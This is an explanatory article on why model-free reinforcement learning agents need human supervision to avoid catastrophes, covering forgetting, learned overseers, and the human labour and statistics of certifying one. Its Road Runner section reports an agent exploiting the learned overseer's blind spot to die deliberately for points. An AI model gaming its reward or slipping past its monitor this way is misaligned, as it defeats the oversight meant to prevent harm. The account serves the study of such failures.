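# The cost of human supervision for model-free reinforcement learning in real environments, and the case for scalable oversight

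## Why can a model-free agent not learn to avoid catastrophes on its own?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Nobody shows it the right action, but over many attempts it shifts towards whatever has brought more reward. This works well in games and simulators, where the agent can start again after a failed attempt. On a road or in an operating theatre, some errors are permanent, and the usual safeguard is a person who watches the agent and stops it in time. That person's hours are expensive, and a learning agent may need millions of steps. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make human supervision go further, including scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising reliably when direct human evaluation is too expensive or too difficult. Whether any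 of these methods helps depends on why the agent needs a supervisor.

### A car that learns to drive

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a two-seater electric car to keep to its lane, starting from a neural network with random settings and using a single camera on the roof. Their experiment illustrates the basic parts of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment, here the camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. An *action* is what the agent chooses to do, here setting a steering angle and target speed. The *reward* was forward speed, and an attempt (an *episode*) ended when the safety driver took the controls, so the total reward was roughly the distance the car covered without help. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. To find a better policy, the agent also has to try new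 actions, which is called *exploration*. Here that meant adding random noise to the car's commands. The researchers had to tune the noise with the driver in mind, since more noise covers more situations but makes the car's behavior harder to anticipate.

Training aims at the highest *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 (0.9 for the car). Many algorithms estimate an action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes the standard method, Q-learning. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Every number in that update comes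 from a step the agent has taken or from its own earlier estimates.

A *model-free* method learns a policy or action values directly from experience, without learning to predict what actions will do. A *model-based* method first learns such a predictor and then uses it to choose actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still treats this distinction as the first fundamental division among reinforcement learning algorithms. Kendall and colleagues, who chose a model-free algorithm, write that model-free learning can in theory master any task but needs more data, while a model-based agent can only be as good as its model.

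"Learning to Drive in a Day" tested two versions of a driving agent on a 250-metre stretch of private road, at no more than 10 km/h. The first learned in 35 episodes and 37 minutes to drive the stretch with a single takeover. The second, which compressed the camera image before learning from it, needed 11 episodes and 15 minutes and then drove the stretch with no takeovers. The first version's training covered 299 metres in total, so its episodes averaged under nine metres, and a person had to be ready to take the wheel every few seconds. That person kept the car on the road, ended the episode (which was the agent's penalty for bad driving), and steered back to the middle of the lane for the next try.

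### What counts as a catastrophe

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses "catastrophic" only for actions that the person overseeing the agent would never accept, even in the first minutes of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly or drift out of its lane at low speed, but it may not hit a pedestrian, even on its first day. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the word for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, a wrecked robotic vehicle or a society-wide disaster. The supervisor's verdict is the more practical test, because nobody has to write down in advance what irreparable means. On either definition one occurrence is too many, so an agent that reduces its collisions from ten a day to one a month has still failed, even though it has done well by the usual standards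 of machine learning.

Catastrophes also differ in how early someone must act to prevent them. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if a change of course just before it is enough to prevent it. Others must be prevented much earlier. In the table-tennis video game Pong, a player who is about to lose a point often cannot save it, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames before. Such delays make learning harder, because the agent discounts later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value used for the Pong agent, a penalty that arrives 300 steps after the mistake counts for only about 5 per cent of its full value at the moment of the mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The delays also make supervision harder. A person with no skill at the game can stop a locally avoidable catastrophe, but preventing the other kind requires someone who understands the environment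 well enough to foresee it.

### Heaven or Hell

Saunders and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. This follows from the update rule above. A designer can put a penalty of minus one million for hitting a pedestrian into the reward function, but the agent receives that penalty only after a collision. Until then, its estimate for the fatal action depends on the network's initial settings and its experience of other actions. Even one collision might not be enough. Saunders says in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that the agent would have to run people over and receive the penalty many times before it learned.

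An agent may learn to avoid a catastrophe after experiencing only a similar one. A network penalised for clipping one kerb, for example, will probably steer away from other kerbs. But it still has to clip the first kerb, and learning to avoid kerbs teaches it little about handling a level crossing.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent chooses between two actions, one of which leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, over T steps. In one world the first action leads to Heaven, and in a second, otherwise identical world it leads to Hell. Before its first move the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the worlds, so it picks the first action with the same probability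 p in both. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and at least one of these is a half or more. In that world its expected loss, compared with an agent that knew the right action, is at least T/2. More data does not help, because it all arrives after the choice. Caution does not help either, because an agent that always took a third option of staying put would never reach Heaven.

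Many proofs in reinforcement learning theory show that agents learn to act well. Most of these show that the agent's average *regret* per step, the gap between a reference policy's reward and its own, shrinks to zero. Plaut and colleagues classify the assumptions that make this possible. Some proofs assume that the agent is periodically returned to a starting state. Others assume that every state can be reached from every other, so no error is permanent. A third group compares the agent with the reference policy only on the states the agent has reached. An agent trapped where all actions are equally bad then counts as successful, because the reference policy could do no better from there.

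An agent's average error rate can also go to zero while its total number of errors keeps growing. If it makes √T errors in T steps, it has made a thousand errors by the millionth step. Common exploration rules do even less to avoid errors. Under the "ε-greedy" rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and ten actions, it takes each action at least once every hundred steps on average, however low it estimates that action's value to be.

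In a game or a laboratory these assumptions are true and do no harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell grant as much, and reply that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the real world that the laboratory did not contain. Kendall's car fits their point rather well. It could begin each episode from the middle of the lane because a person had kept it out of the ditch and driven it back. (A mentor who answers questions can break the deadlock of Heaven or Hell, under further assumptions, as both of these papers prove.)

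### Learning a danger and forgetting it

Even when an agent can survive a few catastrophes, it may not learn to avoid them permanently. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that their agents learned to avoid a danger, stopped encountering it, and later went back into it, repeatedly, for as long as training lasted.

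The cause is how neural networks store what they learn. An agent that keeps a table, with one entry for each state and action, changes the entry for a deadly action only when it tries that action again. In a network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so training on new examples also changes the outputs for old ones. Researchers call the resulting loss *catastrophic forgetting*, where "catastrophic" describes the loss of knowledge, not harm. A good policy worsens the problem, because avoiding danger removes it from the agent's training data. If an agent crashes 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and never again, crashes make up 1 per cent of its experience at that point and 0.001 per cent after ten million steps. Many systems train only on a buffer of recent experience, where the share eventually falls to zero.

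Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, and earns a reward equal to its position. Going past either end is fatal. The solution is simply to move right below some threshold and left above it. A standard deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q) quickly found a good policy, but with further training it switched to always moving right, which took the player over the edge. On Cart-Pole, the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the same algorithm settled at a constant failure rate.

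The proposed remedy, "intrinsic fear", adds a second network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, the *fear radius*. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both, so dangerous states always make up half of its examples. The agent subtracts the network's prediction, multiplied by a constant λ, from its usual learning target. In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a longer radius. A warning in the last five moves came too late to save the pole, so the radius was widened to 20, which illustrates the distinction between last-moment and foreseeable catastrophes. Intrinsic fear was also tested on three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe.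 In Asteroids, the agent scored higher and died less. In Freeway, it learned to cross the road, while the ordinary network scored nothing in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often as the ordinary network.

The Seaquest result shows that an agent may still accept a penalty if the reward is large enough. Intrinsic fear also fills its danger buffer with catastrophes that have already happened. Lipton and colleagues make only the modest assumption that someone can recognise a catastrophe after it occurs, but this means the method can reduce repeated catastrophes without preventing the first.

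Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. Saunders and colleagues saw the same relapse in Pong, and it became much rarer when they stopped the agent from learning. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Restarting some episodes from situations that had previously ended badly made the agent more cautious but did not improve its average reward. Lipton's group had likewise found that replaying catastrophes more often brought no gain over the plain network. Replay does help in other settings, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) lists it among the usual mitigations, along with conservative updates that keep a new policy close to the old one. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual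 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts continual learning among the major unresolved problems of machine learning, with forgetting as a significant barrier to it.

That last work, like much of the recent literature, is about agents that forget one task while learning another. The evidence for forgetting a danger within a single task is more limited, and comes from studies of toy problems, a few games and a control problem from 2016 to 2018. The mechanism is general enough that one should expect such forgetting wherever a network keeps learning from its own behaviour, but how often a present-day agent would relapse is unknown.

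*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) extends the fear idea to try to prevent the first disaster as well. The agent is given a few short image sequences of fatal situations. A memory network compares what the agent sees with these examples, and the agent receives a penalty based on the resemblance. It learned to avoid fatal states without having to enter them. The method was tested in one small simulated environment, and the threshold for fear had to be set carefully because some settings produced behaviour that the paper compares to an anxiety disorder. Someone also has to supply the examples, so the method covers only the dangers that person thought of.

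### Ways round a human supervisor

An agent can have its accidents in a simulator, but what it learns there about danger carries over to the real world only as far as the simulator is accurate. Kendall and colleagues used a simulator to choose their learning rates and noise settings, but still trained the car on the road with a driver in it. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues thought simulators were least likely to be accurate where accuracy matters most, in tasks that involve people, because people change strategy in response to what the machine does and nobody knew how to simulate that reasoning. Simulated streets may look far more convincing now, but better graphics don't make simulated people react as real people would.

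Starting from human demonstrations gives the agent a policy that is much safer than a random one, but the agent then has to stay close to the situations it saw. Demonstrators cannot cover every situation, and nothing ensures that the agent's departures from their behaviour are harmless. Further training by reinforcement can also erase what the demonstrations taught. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) describes agents that learned a long chain of sub-tasks from demonstrations and then continued with reinforcement learning. They got better at the early sub-tasks, which they met all the time, and noticeably worse at the later, rarer ones, because most of the updates concerned the early sub-tasks and overwrote what the agents had learned about the rest. The paper uses a replay method to counter this. Demonstrated reactions to emergencies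 are especially vulnerable to being overwritten in this way because they are so rare.

Engineers can write rules against dangers they know beforehand. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, gave a simulated car a hand-written rule that enforces a minimum gap to other vehicles. Such a rule works from the start, and the agent cannot forget it. Plaut and colleagues point out that the theory on agents under such constraints assumes either that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, or that it starts with a policy known to be safe and someone resets it from time to time. A rule against harming anyone in a kitchen is harder to write than a minimum gap, and Saunders and colleagues conclude that hand-coding fails in complex domains because the accidents there are too diverse.

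A learned model of the world is the most interesting alternative to trial and error, because an agent that can predict the result of an action doesn't need to try it. Saunders and colleagues draw a comparison with chemists, who avoid some substances to which no human has ever been exposed. An agent might likewise explore the safe parts of its environment and infer what lies beyond them. Baheri and colleagues tried something similar. Besides using the fixed rule, their system learned from driving data to predict several steps ahead, and it penalised the agent when it predicted a collision or a near miss. However, Sanchez and colleagues object that agents which learn their own model of dangerous actions have to sample dangerous states to do it. An agent that has never sampled them needs its model to be right where it has no data. The model can be right there if the world is regular, as chemistry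 is, but the agent can't check this without trying the actions it is meant to avoid.

These methods combine well, and using several together would make catastrophes rarer. But none of them is guaranteed to prevent the first catastrophe of an unforeseen kind. Saunders and colleagues concluded in 2017 that, for model-free agents, only a human ready to step in could prevent all catastrophes.

### Before the act and after it

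An *intervention* takes place when a human, or a program standing in for one, stops or replaces the agent's action before it takes effect. In grading, someone judges the result after the agent acts, and the judgement becomes a reward or an item of training data. Grading suits any setting where a bad act is tolerable, such as a simulator, where *Q&A with William Saunders* notes that one can let the catastrophe happen and correct the agent afterwards. A grader can work a week later and look at only a sample of episodes, but an intervener has to be present at every step where something might go wrong, and act before the environment does. Making grading cheaper would therefore not reduce the hours an intervener has to work. Saunders adds that even safety drivers find it hard to notice a problem in time, though he also mentions that it is often easier to check that an action is safe than to specify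 the best one.

Researchers measure human effort in different units, and readers can easily mistake a saving in one for a saving in another. A *label* is one recorded judgement in a training set, for instance that an action was catastrophic in a given state. *Watching time* is the hours a person must stay attentive, whether or not anything happens. The *intervention rate* is the share of time steps in which the human controls the agent. A *query* is one request for a human judgement.

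If a safety driver has the wheel for five minutes of an eight-hour shift, the intervention rate is about 1 per cent. That rate will fall as the car improves, but the driver will still have to watch for all eight hours. If the system records ten steps a second and treats every step without a takeover as approved, the shift yields 288,000 labels, nearly all of them "safe". If the car instead drives alone and requests advice twenty times, this saves supervision time only if the car can stop safely and wait for each answer. Otherwise, someone still has to sit in it for eight hours.

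## What happened when a human blocked every dangerous action?

Saunders and three colleagues put their case for a human overseer into practice. Two of them watched agents learn three Atari video games and blocked every move they considered catastrophic. After about four hours per game, a program trained on their decisions took over. In two games the program blocked every later catastrophe, but in the third the agent found a way past it.

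### From human to classifier

In Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), the agent proposes an action a in the current state s at each time step, and a human checks it before it reaches the environment. If the human finds the action acceptable, it goes through and the agent gets its normal reward. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward that a* earned. Without the penalty, the agent might be rewarded after proposing a catastrophic action and learn to keep proposing it.

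*Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the four authors, illustrates this with Pong. The agent moves its paddle down, and the human allows it. When the agent chooses "down" again just above a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, the human blocks the move and sends "up" instead.

The program also saves each decision as a label, together with the state and the proposed action. After a few hours, the researchers pause the game and train a classifier to predict the human's decisions. If it does well on labels kept out of the training set, it takes over the blocking and penalising from the human. A classifier in this role is a *learned overseer* (the paper calls it the "Blocker"). It stays in place permanently, so it can still stop an agent that explores at random or has forgotten an old penalty.

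The human does not need to know how the agent works inside, an idea that comes from an earlier project by some of the same people. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that moves around a small grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the overseer keeps it on the same square and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives this penalty but no signal that anyone intervened. In the experiments, a program played the human's part because the job would have been a huge amount of work for a real person.

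Abel and colleagues also worked out how well an overseer has to understand the task. Suppose its estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most β, and it blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one. It never blocks the best action, because even if it rates that action β too low and another β too high, the best action's estimate is at most 2β below the other's. Any action it allows has a true value within 4β of the best (2β from the blocking rule and 2β from the two errors). An overseer with only rough knowledge can therefore prevent catastrophes without blocking the best action, as long as every catastrophic action is more than 4β worse than the best one.

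### Three games and their catastrophes

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, and researchers normally let their agents die millions of times, so Saunders and colleagues had to define certain outcomes as catastrophic. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not lose a life on the first level.

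Saunders and Sastry watched the game themselves, at a reduced speed so that they could react. The paper gives the length of this phase as 4.5 hours in some places and four in others, and Evans puts the number of frames (single images of the game) at 10,000 to 20,000. The learned overseer then took over for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at its usual speed.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. Once the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the human had no chance to label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. This is easy in a game, but on a road it would mean deliberately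 putting a car into dangerous positions.

The learned overseer was a small neural network that scored each proposed action from 0 to 1, given the screen image, and blocked any action that scored above a threshold. Letting a catastrophic action through (a *false negative*) is far worse here than blocking a harmless one. The threshold could therefore start very low, even though the network then blocked many harmless actions, and rise only until the agent could learn the game.

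The overseer also needs a replacement for each blocked action. In Pong this was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, with a penalty for each blocked choice. The overseer never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, even if it rated every available action as catastrophic, so the agent always had a move.

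### Blocking compared with penalties alone

The study's main comparison was with agents that received the penalty but were free to take the catastrophic action once the human phase ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The Space Invaders agent used an algorithm that reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the reward for one success was enough to cancel the penalty for a catastrophe. The comparison is weaker there because such a small penalty was unlikely to deter the agent reliably.

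Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone reduced the number considerably, but the rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any game. With the learned overseer, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well.

Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, even though the agent's commands sometimes had effects it had not chosen. Their blocked agents appeared to improve faster than the penalised ones and scored much better overall. Evans's slides include pages of an earlier draft in which the blocked Pong agent ended slightly behind on points, because the overseer also stopped some safe moves, but the penalised agent caused hundreds of catastrophes.

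The handover also saved most of the time a human would have spent watching. In a short conference version from 2018, Saunders and colleagues report that labeling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and they estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would take 125 hours. At the stated rate it would take 500 hours, but 125 makes sense if the 40,000 were decisions rather than frames, since the agent chose an action only every fourth frame.

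### A classifier for other agents

A learned overseer is more useful if it can protect agents other than the one it was trained on, because researchers often try several algorithms on a task and would otherwise have to repeat the human phase for each one. Saunders and colleagues tested their Pong overseer on agents with different network designs, on one that used a different learning algorithm, and on one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The overseer blocked every catastrophe these agents attempted, without preventing any of them from mastering the game.

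The draft in Evans's slides suggests why. The researchers ran the overseer on all of the roughly 1,000 frames of one game and plotted its output against the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. The human had always stepped in before that distance fell below 20 (in the plot's units), so the training data contained no closer frames. The overseer still blocked every "down" move at closer range, though with decreasing confidence. It also unnecessarily blocked most "up" moves there. To prevent every catastrophe in Pong, the overseer only had to learn roughly how low the paddle was and which way it was about to move, and an agent trying to reach the zone has few ways around such a simple rule.

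### Chance or forgetting?

The penalised Pong agent kept returning to the forbidden zone even though it could never gain by doing so. This may have been chance, because its algorithm, A3C, draws each action at random according to learned probabilities, so even a very unlikely action comes up occasionally. It may also have been the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. To separate these explanations, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent attempted a catastrophe when they switched off the random draw (so that it always took its most probable action), the learning, or both.

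| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable action | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random draw | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable action | No | 0 (0) |

Removing the random draw made the agent attempt catastrophes more than six times as often while it was still learning, which suggests that chance was not the main cause. Switching off learning cut the rate to a quarter with the random draw and to zero without it. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. According to the draft, this probability stayed low most of the time but periodically rose until the agent tried the action again.

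This is good evidence that continued learning caused the relapses, and forgetting is the most natural explanation. But the experiment covers one game and one algorithm, and switching off learning removes every effect of further training, not just forgetting. The result may also depend on when learning was switched off, because the probability varied so much that the agent might have behaved worse if it had been stopped at another moment.

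The choice of algorithm probably mattered too. A3C learns from its latest steps (20 at a time in this study) and doesn't store older ones, so it can't train again on a penalty it received long ago. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned several parking manoeuvres in turn. An algorithm that didn't store old examples showed signs of forgetting the earlier manoeuvres, while one that did kept its skill as long as enough of them remained in storage. The Pong agent had only one task, but *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) argues that agents with a single task forget too.

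### How the Road Runner agent got past the overseer

Road Runner has more ways to die than Pong has ways to enter the forbidden zone. The Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* documentation mentions the coyote, his rocket and his cannon, as well as trucks, land mines and cliffs. On the first level the main danger is the coyote, and the bird can easily avoid him by running away. But an agent can score more by dying at exactly the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that reinforcement learning agents discover this trick.

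The first full attempt with a learned overseer seemed to work for a long time, with very few deaths apart from some brief spikes. Then, after about 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The overseer still blocked the usual version of this trick. It presumably missed this one because an agent at the top of the screen looked unlike the deaths in its training data.

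The agent found the overseer's mistakes by trying things at random, not by planning to deceive it. When it came across a death that the overseer didn't recognise, it received points instead of a penalty and learned to repeat it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes. A rare error by the overseer can therefore become common, because the agent gets more points by exploiting it. This is also why a good result on held-out labels gives limited reassurance. Those labels come from the agent's early play, and by frame 16 million it was doing things it had never done while the human was watching. Such a change in the situations a model encounters is called *distribution shift*.

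The researchers then found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the overseer. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent with no oversight had a rate of 0.005. Even at the lowest rate, an agent still dies a thousand times in ten million frames, and the study's goal was zero. The 2018 conference version covers only Pong and Space Invaders.

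### Conditions that favoured the scheme

The overseers, Saunders and Sastry, had invented the study's artificial catastrophes themselves. They knew exactly what counted as dangerous and how the classifier would use their labels, but they still made enough mistakes in Road Runner to matter. Hired supervisors given a vaguer instruction, such as "stop the car if it drives dangerously", would probably also disagree with one another.

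All three catastrophes were also locally avoidable, so the human only had to recognise the danger and make one safe move. Evans gives a counterexample of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where braking at the last moment is useless. He suggests that the human could block actions well before they become dangerous, which would also leave room for human error and might give the classifier an easier rule to learn. But blocking actions that early prevents the agent from doing some useful things. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) think the scheme's ways of replacing blocked actions are unsuitable for dangers of this kind. Their own system uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead before it allows an action.

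The human also needs time to react. Saunders and Sastry could slow the game down, but nobody can slow down traffic. Some computer tasks can be slowed down, but the delay may make learning too slow to be practical. *Q&A with William Saunders* adds that a supervisor who is part of the agent's environment must be able to block any action that would harm or manipulate them or interfere with their channel of communication.

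Finally, the agents could cause all of these catastrophes from the start of the game, so the human saw many examples within a few hours. If the danger had first appeared on the second level of Road Runner, the human would have had to keep watching until the agent got there. Saunders and colleagues expected this to increase the human labour by orders of magnitude.

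## How does the human labour grow with the environment?

A person has to watch for only four hours per Atari game. To estimate how long the same scheme would take in a harder environment, Saunders and colleagues wrote the length of the human phase as a product of three numbers and measured each of them in Pong. The product can grow very quickly, and it does not include the time needed to check that the finished overseer works.

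### The labour formula

The human phase has to last until the classifier has enough labels to learn from. Most of the agent's proposed actions are harmless, and a classifier that has seen almost no catastrophes cannot recognise one. Suppose it needs k examples of catastrophes, the human sees ρ observations for every catastrophe among them, and each observation takes t seconds to judge. The human time is then

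C = t × ρ × k

An observation is one state and the action the agent proposes in it. The catastrophes counted here are proposals that the human blocks, so they do no harm.

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the classifier trained on 120 catastrophes. The labelling therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The human judged roughly 20,000 observations and spent a little over two minutes finding each catastrophe.

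The formula does not predict ρ or k for a new environment, so someone has to measure or guess them. Both were small in Pong, where the danger followed a simple rule and the untrained agent kept steering into the forbidden zone.

### Why a safer agent makes its overseer more expensive

After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Saunders and colleagues consider an agent that is this careful from the start, for instance from training in a similar environment. Such an agent might still need an overseer, since its caution may not carry over perfectly to the new game. The human time would then be 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. At 40 hours a week, it would take well over a year to train a classifier to recognise the bottom of the screen.

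In this example, the careful agent makes fewer of the mistakes that the classifier has to learn from, so a person now has to watch for 22 hours to collect each one, even though the danger and the classifier are the same as before.

The same thing can happen in the middle of a human phase, because the agent learns from its penalties. If the Pong agent had become careful after the first 60 catastrophes, the remaining 60 would have taken another 56 days. Xu and colleagues, who used the formula to plan their own human phase, avoided this by hiding the penalties from the agent while the human was labelling. They also started some episodes close to the obstacle it was supposed to avoid. With both changes, labelling took about three hours in two simulated control tasks and five in a third.

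### Variety, rarity and delay

More varied catastrophes raise k. If an environment had ten unrelated dangers, all equally common and each as easy to learn as the one in Pong, the classifier would need 1,200 examples, which would take 44 hours at Pong's first ratio. If one of them instead accounted for only 1 per cent of the catastrophes, the human would have to see 12,000 to collect 120 of that kind, which would take about 440 hours. The rarest kind of danger therefore determines when the human can stop. In Road Runner, where the bird can die in many ways, 20,000 labelled frames were not enough, but nobody has measured how many would have been.

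Rarer catastrophes raise ρ, and the human time rises in proportion. This is true however simple the danger is, because the human spends nearly all of the time looking at safe actions.

An agent can't reach some dangers, such as those on a game's later levels, until it has learned to play well. The formula accounts for this delay only through ρ, which is an average over the whole human phase, including the long stretch before the catastrophe was possible. But unlike a rare danger, a late one may be very common once the agent reaches it, so a person who can start the agent at that point avoids the entire wait.

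### A year of Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large set of rooms, many with ledges to fall from. Suppose that walking off a ledge is a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues thought that the algorithms of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a human would need at least a year to oversee those frames.

The paper doesn't show how it reached its estimate of a year, and the result depends heavily on how fast the human works and how many frames need a judgement. It assumes a human can work no faster than 0.1 seconds per observation, which is eight times faster than the labelling in Pong. Many Atari agents, including the Space Invaders agent, choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so there are a quarter as many decisions to check. The table gives the time for 100 million frames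 if the human never rests.

| Seconds per label | A label for every frame | A label for every fourth frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 116 days | 29 days |
| 0.8 | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

Labelling every frame at the fastest rate would take about 2,800 hours, or 16 months of 40-hour weeks, which is consistent with "at least a year". At the speed of the Pong labelling, it would take more than ten working years. Skipping frames divides both figures by four, but the human can then step in only at every fourth frame, which is too late for some dangers.

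The estimate may be too low, because one hundred million frames would get the agent into each room, but the classifier might need to see many falls from each type of ledge. It may also be too high, because an agent spends much of its time in rooms it already knows, and the human could in principle take a break then if there were a reliable way to call them back. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude for a person who watches everything.

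### Proving that an overseer is reliable

Training an overseer doesn't establish how often it fails. If it misses a fraction p of catastrophes, the chance that it catches N independent catastrophes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 3/N, this chance is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. So after N catches and no misses, the miss rate is below 3/N with 95 per cent confidence.

Medical statisticians use the same rule for complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no deaths in a series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 3 per cent, but not one of 1 or 2 per cent.

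If an overseer caught all of 120 new catastrophes, as many as the Pong classifier had for training, its miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 catastrophes without a miss. At Pong's first ratio, a human would need 111 hours to see that many. At the second, it would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 3,000 = 240 million seconds, or about 7.6 years without a break. The human would have to watch throughout, because in a real environment any catastrophe the overseer misses will happen unless the human stops it. Saunders and colleagues do not make this calculation, which applies the 3/N rule to their Pong figures.

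A single miss would make the test longer. Without retraining, the test would need about 4,700 catastrophes in total, with no second miss, to establish the same rate. The sensible response to a miss is to retrain the classifier, but the count then restarts from zero because the old classifier made the earlier catches.

A Bayesian would object that the 3/N rule ignores everything one knows apart from the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred, and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. The objection is fair for Pong, where the classifier's output shows that it has learned a simple rule about height and direction. It is much weaker in an environment with dangers nobody has listed, because one has little prior information about how a classifier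 will treat them.

### Why the tests are not independent

The 3/N rule holds only if each test is an independent draw from the situations the overseer will face later. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a hundred blocked moves during one approach to the forbidden zone may provide little more evidence than one test. Counting approaches instead of frames would fix this, but collecting enough tests would take longer.

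Changes in the agent are harder to deal with. The successful blocks before the Road Runner agent found its loophole were evidence only about its earlier habits. Once it found the loophole, it kept using it. The first failure therefore made further failures much more likely, which would not happen in a series of independent tests.

If the agent's learning were paused during the test, the rule would give a valid bound for that fixed agent, but the bound would no longer hold once training resumed.

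Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further phases of labelling when the agent begins to face different situations. The formula applies to each phase, and the later ones are likely to need the most labour, because by then the agent avoids most of the dangers it knows and ρ is high.

### Three hundred million miles

The best-known use of these statistics in machine safety is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/N rule, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover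 that distance, and with a safety driver in each car, people would spend 11 million hours supervising.

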